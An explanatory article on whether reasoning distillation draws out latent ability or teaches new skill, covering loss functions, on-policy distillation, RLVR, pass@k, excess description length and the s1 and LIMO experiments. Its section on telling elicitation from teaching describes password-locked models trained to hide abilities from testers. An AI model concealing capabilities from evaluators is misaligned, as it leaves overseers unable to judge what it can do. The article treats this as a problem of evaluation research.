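# Reasoning distillation: does it draw out a base model's latent ability or teach new skill?

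## What is reasoning distillation, and what is in dispute?

Reasoning distillation improves a language model (the student) by training it to imitate the written reasoning of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). It takes little computation compared with the training that produced either model, and it can work with very few examples. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics competition with 1,000 examples. Researchers disagree about why it works. The examples may draw out an ability the student already had, which is called elicitation, or they may teach it a new one. The answer matters for proposals to limit AI by limiting the computation used in training, because a method that could teach new abilities with little computation would be a way around such limits.

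### Pretraining, base models and reasoning traces

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of its training. The model processes a very large body of text, and at each position the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the reasoning model it later built from that base model. Many developers end pretraining with a stretch of selected data, often rich in mathematics, code and model-written solutions, and call that stretch mid-training.

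A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues text well, but it may not answer a question. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests with good responses. The resulting model behaves like an assistant.

Papers on distillation are often loose about this difference. Muennighoff and colleagues call Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct their base model, though its developer, Alibaba, had already instruction-tuned it. "Starting model" is a safer term for the model that distillation or reinforcement learning begins from. An ability already present in an instruction-tuned starting model may have come from the instruction data rather than from pretraining.

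A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, and this working is its reasoning trace. Here is an invented one, for the question of what remainder 7¹⁰⁰ leaves on division by 5:

> 7 leaves remainder 2, so I need 2¹⁰⁰. The remainders of the powers of 2 go 2, 4, 3, 1 and repeat, and 100 is exactly 25 rounds, so the answer is 2.
> Wait, a full round ends on 1, not on 2. Check: 2⁴ = 16, which leaves 1. The answer is 1.

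Real traces are much longer. The mathematics examples DeepSeek prepared for fine-tuning averaged about 6,100 tokens each. In the second line of the invented trace, the writer doubts a step, checks it and corrects it, which is the sort of thing a textbook solution leaves out.

### How distillation works

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Developers choose problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. For some others DeepSeek gave a second model the correct answer and had it judge the response.
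2. The teacher attempts each problem, often several times, and the developers save the full trace along with the answer.
3. The developers filter the results. DeepSeek kept only correct responses and threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which the company added about 200,000 on other tasks such as writing and translation.
4. The developers fine-tune the student on this text, which means that they continue its training, token by token, on the new examples.

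DeepSeek applied the last step to open Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and did no reinforcement learning on them afterwards.

Fine-tuning minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the student predicts the teacher's text. For a problem $x$ and a text $y$ of $T$ tokens (the trace and then the answer), it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

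where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to token $y_t$ after seeing the problem and all the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. A token to which the student gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest where the teacher wrote something that the student considered unlikely. The version in *HEAL* (2026), a paper on reasoning distillation, splits the sum into one part for the trace and another for the answer. Since the trace is usually far longer, most of what the student practises is the working.

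This is the same loss as in pretraining, applied to different text. The same formula can produce an update that strengthens an existing behavior or one that adds a new behavior, so the procedure alone cannot settle the dispute.

### On-policy distillation

A student trained on finished traces practises continuing the teacher's text, but when it works alone it has to continue its own. After a mistake that the teacher would never have made, it is in a position that no example covered. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites an older result from imitation learning that a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's own path can, in the worst case, lead to a total error on the order of $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. This is a concern for traces of several thousand tokens.

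In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes the procedure. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher then processes the attempt in a single pass to compute the probability it would have given each token the student wrote. A token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. The update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. For example, if the student gave a token probability 0.4, the score is −2.3 if the teacher gives it 0.04 and +0.69 if the teacher gives it 0.8.

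In one of the company's examples, a small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher gave its heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

The method has spread quickly. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use it, and *OPD+* (2026) adds DeepSeek V4.

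Both kinds of distillation reduce a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and it depends on which of them comes first. Write $q$ for the teacher's distribution over the next token, $p$ for the student's, and $V$ for the set of all tokens. The forward KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{v \in V} q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

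and it penalises the student for giving little probability to tokens that the teacher favours. The reverse KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v \in V} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

and it penalises the student for giving probability to tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's unfiltered traces amounts to minimising the forward KL divergence, because the loss above, averaged over the teacher's samples, equals that divergence plus a term that does not depend on the student. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL divergence.

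The difference is clearest when the student gives almost no probability to a token that the teacher often produces. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probability 0.5 each, while the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The forward divergence is then about 1.61 and the reverse about 0.64. As the student's smaller probability approaches zero, the forward divergence grows without limit, but the reverse levels off at 0.69. Reverse KL therefore penalises the student only modestly for never producing a token that the teacher produces half the time.

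### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The main alternative to distillation needs no teacher. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems and receives a reward when a program confirms its answer. To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question from the model in training and compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

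$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive $A_i$ and lowers it in those with a negative $A_i$. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0 (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting), and 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If none succeeds, every attempt is average and the question contributes nothing. RLVR thus depends on the starting model already getting some answers right, whereas a distilled student can train on a solution it would never have found. RLVR also provides much less feedback, because it gives one score per attempt while on-policy distillation scores every token.

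### Training compute and compute caps

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3-Base uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so by this rule, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is consistent with the figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

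A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on the FLOP that anyone may use to train a model. Miotti (2023) proposed an early version in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, and Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute appeals to people who draft such rules because it is a key determinant of what a model can do (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025), and because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors might be able to find.

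Distillation uses far less compute than any such threshold. By Thinking Machines' count, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter student on 400,000 examples took about 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of 10²⁴. Generating the traces with the teacher took another 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the on-policy run that followed took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ for student and teacher together. If a cap restrains distilled models at all, it must do so mainly by limiting the pretraining of the model they start from.

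### The two readings

On the elicitation view, a model already has the ability to reason after pretraining, and distillation makes that ability easy to use. Muennighoff and colleagues propose this to explain their own result, suggesting that the model saw large amounts of reasoning during pretraining and that fine-tuning merely activated that ability. *DeepSeek-R1* leans toward the same view, concluding that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

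Suppose a cap limits a student's pretraining to 10²⁴ FLOP, but a much stronger teacher is available, perhaps one that predates the cap. If distillation only elicits latent ability, the student should improve quickly and then plateau. More traces or a better teacher would help little, and further progress would require more or better pretraining. The small amount of compute used for distillation would then be misleading, since a run of 10²⁰ FLOP would depend on the 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining before it. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to increase what a given amount of training compute can achieve, so the student's ceiling would still rise under the cap.

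The teaching reading holds that the traces or scores carry abilities that the student's pretraining did not supply. Li and colleagues argue for something like this in the on-policy case, where they found large gains only when the teacher had capabilities beyond what the student had met in training. If so, a student under the cap should keep improving as its teachers improve, and could end up well above what its pretraining would suggest. That would make the cap less effective, at least for as long as strong teachers are available. But Song and Zheng note that a larger teacher can produce a weaker student when the gap between teacher and student is wide.

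Distillation could both draw out latent ability and teach new skill. A student model might already know the algebra and learn from the traces when to doubt a step. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) raises the possibility that a student imitates the teacher on familiar problems but returns to its earlier behavior on others. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) report that their students learned the teacher's skill at combining steps but few of its facts, though they learned more facts under forward KL. If distillation does both, what matters for a cap is how much of the gain would remain if the student's pretraining had been weaker.

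## How can elicitation be told apart from teaching?

A student's score should rise after distillation whether training elicits a latent ability or teaches a new one, so the rise doesn't show which happened, and the starting score doesn't help much either. Suppose two models each solve 10% of a set of algebra problems before fine-tuning on the same examples and 60% afterward. One had learned algebra in pretraining but usually rambled without giving an answer, while the other had hardly encountered algebra. Their scores are the same before and after, even though training changed them in quite different ways. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability may be indistinguishable from an absent one to anyone who looks only at demonstrated behavior.

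*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes language models deliberately trained to hide certain abilities. They show these abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. A tester without the password would record the weaker model's score, even though the model was trained to have the ability.

Researchers have to measure something besides the score to tell elicitation from teaching. They can check how often the starting model succeeds when it gets many attempts, how much information it absorbs during training, or how short a program can bring it to a given level of performance. Each of these measures can mislead in some cases.

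### Sampling many answers

The simplest check is to let the starting model attempt the same problem many times. If it succeeds in 2% of attempts, training that lifts the rate to 80% has made a rare success common. If it never succeeds but the trained model does, training has more plausibly taught a new skill.

Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt at a problem is correct. All of $k$ independent attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

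$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.02$, pass@k is 2% at $k = 1$, 28% at $k = 16$ and about 92% at $k = 128$. A model's pass@k on a benchmark is the average over the problems.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so testers estimate pass@k from $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) gives the standard formula for one problem:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

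Pass@$k$ is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain at least one correct sample. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 50%.

Pass@$k$ comes from code generation, where a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended it to mathematics and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They treated pass@$k$ at large $k$ as the boundary of a model's capability, and used it to argue that RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more likely, while distillation can add new ones.

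Guessing can inflate pass@k. A grader that checks only the final answer will accept a correct answer from faulty working, and with enough attempts a model will produce one. A model that picked at random among 30 possible answers would have a pass@128 of about 99%. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case on a set of probability problems whose test answers took only 30 different values. The starting model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 samples.

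Competition problems are safer, but guessing can still produce correct answers. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would score 12% at $k = 128$ and 64% at $k = 1{,}024$. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) reports that about 56% of the training problems in MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, have answers that a random guess has a measurable chance of matching, such as small whole numbers, simple fractions or percentages.

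Some studies partly control for lucky guesses. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons. Yue and colleagues included programming tasks, where a guess will almost never pass every test, and read the working by hand for mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model got 25 problems right at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of these, at least one correct answer came with correct working. The same was true of 5 out of 6 such problems on AIME 2024, after they excluded one ambiguous case. Guessing therefore explains few of these rare successes, though 31 problems is a small sample.

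For any $p$ above zero, pass@k approaches 1 as $k$ grows, so a larger $k$ does not make the test stricter. A language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every token, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write out a solution to any problem. Yue and colleagues note that a program picking tokens at random would do the same. They instead use values that are practical to run, such as 128 and 1,024. That is sensible, but the limit is still a choice, and it can change the result. A problem with $p = 0.0005$ has a pass@k of 6% at 128 samples and 40% at 1,024, so it could fall outside the boundary at the first value and inside it at the second.

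Dragoi and colleagues would ask for reliability as well. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. They show that pass@k is a weighted average of this share over all thresholds:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, \text{Cover@}\tau \; d\tau$$

As $k$ grows, the weight moves toward thresholds near zero. At $k = 128$ the average threshold is below 1%, so pass@128 depends heavily on problems that the model solves about one time in a hundred. Anyone testing for latent ability has to count these problems, but they are also the ones the model is most likely to have solved by a lucky guess. A higher threshold $\tau$ screens out the guesses, but also any real ability that the model rarely uses.

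A model can also fail every attempt and still have the ability. A password-locked model sampled without the password would show only its weak behavior, however many samples were drawn. Ordinary prompts can also hide ability, though to a lesser degree. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt, to keep the comparison fair, and the models often produced badly formatted or senseless responses. So a correct answer with sound reasoning is good evidence that the model had the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it didn't.

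### Counting the bits a model absorbs

Donoway and colleagues instead look at how much a model has to learn from the training examples before it predicts them well. If the model already has the ability, it should need to learn little.

Their measure comes from information theory. A model that gives probability $q$ to the correct label (here, the output it is supposed to produce) can encode that label in $-\log_2 q$ bits. This number of bits is the fine-tuning loss with logarithms taken to base 2. A label with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/32 takes 5.

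Now imagine a sender and a receiver with identical copies of the starting model. Both have the $n$ training problems, but only the sender has the labels. The sender encodes the first label using the model's prediction, the receiver decodes it, and both train their copies on it. They do the same with the second label, and so on to the end. The length of the whole message is what the labels cost while the model was still learning. Excess description length (EDL) is that length minus what $n$ new labels would cost once training is over:

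$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \; - \; n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average loss of the final model on unseen examples.

In an invented run with four examples, the losses are 5, 2, 1 and 1 bits and the final test loss is 1 bit. The message is 9 bits long and encoding four new labels would take 4 bits, so the EDL is 5 bits. A second model with the same starting loss and final test loss might have losses of 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, so its EDL is 26 − 8 = 18 bits. The second model has more to learn, but this can't be seen from the starting and final losses alone.

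Donoway and colleagues use toy models to work out what elicitation and teaching should look like on this measure. In the simplest one, the labels are random. Memorizing them doesn't help a model predict new ones, so new labels take as many bits to encode after training as before, and the EDL is about zero. Long training alone therefore does not produce a high EDL.

Another toy model, hypothesis collapse, shows how one example can have a large effect. The learner has a list of rules that might govern the task and sees an example that fits only one of them. With 1,024 equally likely rules, that example removes 10 bits of uncertainty, however short its label. The paper illustrates this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable responses. A model that can produce each of them only needs to find out which kind the task requires,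 which is how the paper describes elicitation. EDL can never exceed the length of the training labels, so it stays small here even if the model's behavior changes completely.

In the toy model of teaching, a skill has many separate parts. The learner sees the parts in random order and cannot generalize until it has seen them all. This is the coupon collector's problem from probability theory, and seeing all $m$ parts takes roughly $m \ln m$ examples. A skill with 50 parts needs about 225 on average. For much of this process, each new example makes the earlier ones more useful, so the learner absorbs more information per example. Once it has seen every part, further examples are mostly repetition.

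The two invented runs above follow these patterns. Suppose that the first run continues with losses of 1 bit, that each run stops after $n$ examples, and that the loss on the next example serves as the test loss:

| Examples trained on | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, EDL per example (bits) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Second run, EDL per example (bits) | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 3.0 | 2.25 |

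In the first run, EDL per example falls from the start, as Donoway and colleagues predict for elicitation. The second run shows the rise they expect in at least some cases of teaching.

Answer format can distort these curves. If every answer has to begin "The answer is", the model learns this within a few examples and its loss drops quickly, so EDL per example falls at first even when the model is about to learn something new. The paper recommends scoring only the answer tokens or normalizing the outputs.

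The paper also previews experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple stories. The curves had the predicted shapes. In the most convincing test, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, so they knew the ability was latent when they then measured a task that needed it. The curve changed from the teaching shape to the elicitation shape, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

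*Bits That Count* measures EDL on a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of what a model could eventually do.

A related experiment counts trained parameters instead of bits. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* compares full fine-tuning with training a few randomly chosen parameters while the rest of the model stays frozen. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions. The pattern also held for reasoning models. So few parameters can store little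 of a new skill, so the result favors elicitation on those tasks. The paper presents the method only as a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original parameters unchanged. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters perform worse than full fine-tuning once the EDL per trained parameter passes a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits in elicitation and above 1 bit in teaching. They regard these thresholds as empirical observations and don't yet have a theory that explains the exact values.

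EDL is more awkward to apply to reasoning distillation than to the arithmetic experiments, because most of the text in a reasoning trace is working, and much of the skill lies in that working. Scoring only the answer leaves the working out, but scoring the whole trace also counts what the student learns about the teacher's phrasing. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* shows that this could matter in practice. Fine-tuning on as few as 29 traces from DeepSeek-R1 made students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters better at predicting the traces, as measured by validation loss, but their reasoning scores rose only slightly or fell.

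EDL has other limits. It depends on the training procedure, so comparisons between models are fair only when the procedure is the same. It is defined for supervised fine-tuning and does not yet extend to reinforcement learning. Rarely used skills also have little effect on it, because a rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of test inputs improves the average by only 0.01 bits. EDL could therefore be low even when a model has learned a new ability, if few of the test problems need it.

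### Measuring the shortest program

The program-length test grew out of an earlier debate about chatbots. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, instruction tuning) teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 prompts and responses, and they report that people in a controlled study judged its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

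Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that such comparisons mostly reward style. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's responses to the same problems in 84.4% of cases.

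They also sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples, and accuracy followed a power law in the number of examples. In a further experiment with news from after the model's pretraining cutoff, post-training made models better at absorbing and using new facts. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

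The news experiment shows that a model can go beyond what it learned in pretraining, though it concerns facts, not skills. The steady gains in reasoning are harder to interpret, because a latent ability might also take thousands of examples to bring out fully. A control described in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* fine-tunes a model on labels it produced itself, so it receives no outside answers. With about 2,000 examples, the best version recovered 91–99% of the gain from training on correct labels. With about 30,000, it recovered a smaller share because the model trained on correct labels improved by more. This would fit the first few thousand examples mostly eliciting existing ability and later ones increasingly teaching new skill, although noise in the model's own labels could have a similar effect.

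Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides were using "capability" and "knowledge" without a clear definition. They replace these words with a length. The complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level when it can use the model:

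$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

The program is a Python script together with any prompt, training data or adapter weights inside it. Standard code libraries and the model itself don't count toward its length. If a short program is enough to get the model to do the task, most of what the task requires must already be in the model.

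No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many programs and kept the best at each length. The shortest programs gave the model a compressed prompt. Middle-sized programs contained compressed examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and the longest contained trained adapter weights. The starting models were checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before any mid-training or instruction tuning.

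Before any adaptation, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or roughly a paragraph of text) raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to 72.2%. A program that small might specify what kind of answer to give, but it could hardly supply arithmetic and English to a model that lacked them. As a check, the researchers ran the same methods on Olmo3-7B with random weights, and it never scored above 1.1%, compared with 67.6% when they used the pretrained weights.

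Results for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, were less favorable to elicitation. After pretraining, it reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. A program that long could contain a complete replacement for the model, which takes up about the same space when stored at two bytes per parameter. Full post-training then raised the best score from 58.4% to 82.8%, and short programs were enough to get most of it. But the post-training data included the GSM8K training set, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the change.

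Their reply to Raghavendra and colleagues is that $\delta$ belongs in the definition. Reaching 72% may take a few hundred bytes while reaching 90% takes far more, so a model can be easy to adapt and still keep improving with more data. Their own results fit this. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program the size of a single image file, and much longer programs did not improve on that substantially. The reply seems right, but it gives up some of the original claim. The paper doesn't specify how short the program or how high the performance must be, so the hypothesis becomes a matter of degree. It also leaves open whether the last gains, which need much longer programs, come from teaching or just from more difficult elicitation.

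The measured lengths are upper bounds, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. How close they come to the minimum depends a good deal on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, on top of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its GSM8K score rose from 76% to 91%. Fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on worked answers reached only 83%. They argue that fine-tuning has to store irrelevant details of the examples along with the useful part, whereas a reward carries information only about which attempts worked. A long program for a distilled student may therefore reflect inefficient storage of the update rather than new skill.

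Format probably accounts for some of that rise, because the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K in a different test setup that Morris and colleagues also report. In that setup, training 13 parameters on harder problems still raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, but the starting model was instruction-tuned, not a pure base model. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and a short program could unlock memorized solutions just as well as a general skill.

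A small number of long traces is weaker evidence for elicitation than a small number of bits, because the traces could contain enough information for some teaching. A thousand traces as long as the ones DeepSeek prepared contain about 6 million tokens. If a student could encode them at one bit per token (an assumption for illustration), they would take up about three-quarters of a megabyte, some 1,400 times the size of the program that took Olmo3-32B to 72.2%.

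### Working definitions

From here on, elicitation means training that makes an ability already in the starting model easy to use, and teaching means training that adds a new one. The capability boundary is the set of problems a model can solve within a large but practical number of samples, in most experiments between a hundred and a few thousand.

A gain is evidence of elicitation if the starting model already solves the problems inside that boundary with sound working, or if very little information is enough to produce the gain. It is evidence of teaching if the starting model fails throughout the sampling budget under reasonable prompts and the improvement also requires a lot of outside information. The second condition is needed because sampling can miss an ability, as with the password-locked models. If a few hundred bits bring out the missed ability, the gain is elicitation, because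 so little information could not have contained the skill. When the starting model succeeds only rarely and needs a lot of data to become reliable, the gain is probably a mixture of the two.

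## How far can about a thousand reasoning traces take a model?

Much of the case for elicitation rests on two papers from early 2025. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces, and Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same model on 817. The model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 nearly doubled in the first experiment and more than tripled in the second. A thousand worked solutions seem far too few to teach competition mathematics to a model that can't do it, so both papers suggest that the model already had the ability. But we can't tell from the number of examples alone where the gains came from.

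### The s1 experiment

Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and used Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to generate a trace and an answer for each. They then cut the set to 1,000 in three stages.

1. For quality, they removed questions on which the call to Gemini had failed, and questions with formatting problems such as references to missing images.
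2. For difficulty, they removed questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already answer.
3. For diversity, they sorted the rest by subject, then repeatedly picked a subject at random and a question within it, favoring questions with long traces.

They didn't require the traces to be right. Their grader accepted the final answer in only 53.6% of the 1,000.

Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The resulting model, s1-32B, solved 15 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 (50.0%), up from 8 (26.7%) before fine-tuning. Gemini, its teacher, scored 60.0%, so fine-tuning closed about 70% of the gap. Scores also rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

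To test whether the selection mattered, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on other subsets of the data. For these runs they capped the reasoning at about 30,000 tokens, which changes some scores slightly.

| Training set | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 random traces | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
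| 1,000 longest traces | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| The selected 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Simpler selection rules lowered the AIME 2024 score by 13 to 23 points. Training on all the data raised it by 3 points, or one problem, but took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. Because the test has so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for that 3-point difference runs from −13 to +20 points.

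On MATH500, every subset of about a thousand traces brought the score above 90%, which is roughly what one might expect if the traces only had to switch on an existing ability. On AIME 2024, however, the evenly spread set left the model's score unchanged. So a thousand traces from a strong teacher can be enough for hard problems, but only if they are well chosen.

### Budget forcing

People usually quote a score of 56.7% for s1-32B, which includes the effect of budget forcing, a way to control how long the model reasons at test time. A reasoning model writes a special marker when it stops reasoning and begins its answer. To shorten the reasoning, the tester inserts that marker early, and the model has to answer based on its reasoning so far. To lengthen it, the tester blocks the marker and appends "Wait", after which the model often rechecks its work.

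Muennighoff and colleagues found that blocking the marker repeatedly raised s1-32B's score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems, before the benefit levelled off at about six blocks. When they blocked the marker twice, adding "Wait" gave 53.3%, one problem more than the 50.0% they got by adding "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no word.

They also plotted accuracy against the length of the reasoning and got a rising curve, like the one OpenAI had published for its o1 model. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that most of the curve came from cutting the reasoning short. A model that has to answer before it has finished reasoning gets more problems wrong, and its accuracy falls further as the limit is lowered. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which Wu classes as not trained on long traces, produced similar curves.

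Lengthening the model's reasoning did much less. Wu went through the published outputs of s1-32B and found that most answers stayed the same after each "Wait". The early changes came from two problems. The model had only the first right after one "Wait" and only the second right after two. Beyond four "Waits", the score went up and down as the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. Someone who didn't know the correct answers couldn't tell when to stop adding "Wait".

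*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025), which covers LIMO's model and two other reasoning models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, also finds that longer traces did not consistently improve accuracy. Correct solutions were often shorter than incorrect ones to the same question. The 50.0% figure is therefore the better measure of what the 1,000 traces did, because the last two problems depend on an intervention that is hard to rely on.

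### LIMO and its hypothesis

Ye and colleagues ran a similar experiment with different data and got a bigger gain. In the first version of their paper, training on 817 examples raised the AIME 2024 score from 16.5% to 57.1%. They later replaced the training set with a revised set of 800 examples, and the project page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), now lists both. The model trained on the revised set scored 63.3%, and one trained on only its best 400 examples scored 57.5%.

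The selection for the revised set began with tens of millions of problems. Ye and colleagues dropped those that a small mathematics model solved within four attempts. They then had a stronger reasoning model try each remaining problem 32 times and kept the 2,125 that it solved between one and three times. Three reasoning models wrote solutions to these problems, and a simple formula ranked the solutions, giving higher scores for length, checking words such as "verify", tentative words such as "perhaps", and connectives such as "therefore". The formula measures only how a solution is written, though a separate filter dealt with accuracy.

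In the first of two further tests of what makes a good example, Ye and colleagues took 500 problems that each had several correct solutions and sorted the solutions into five levels with a formula of this kind. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each level. The copy trained on the top level beat the one trained on the bottom level by about 15 points on AIME 2024. The problems were the same and every solution was correct, so the difference came from the way the solutions were written.

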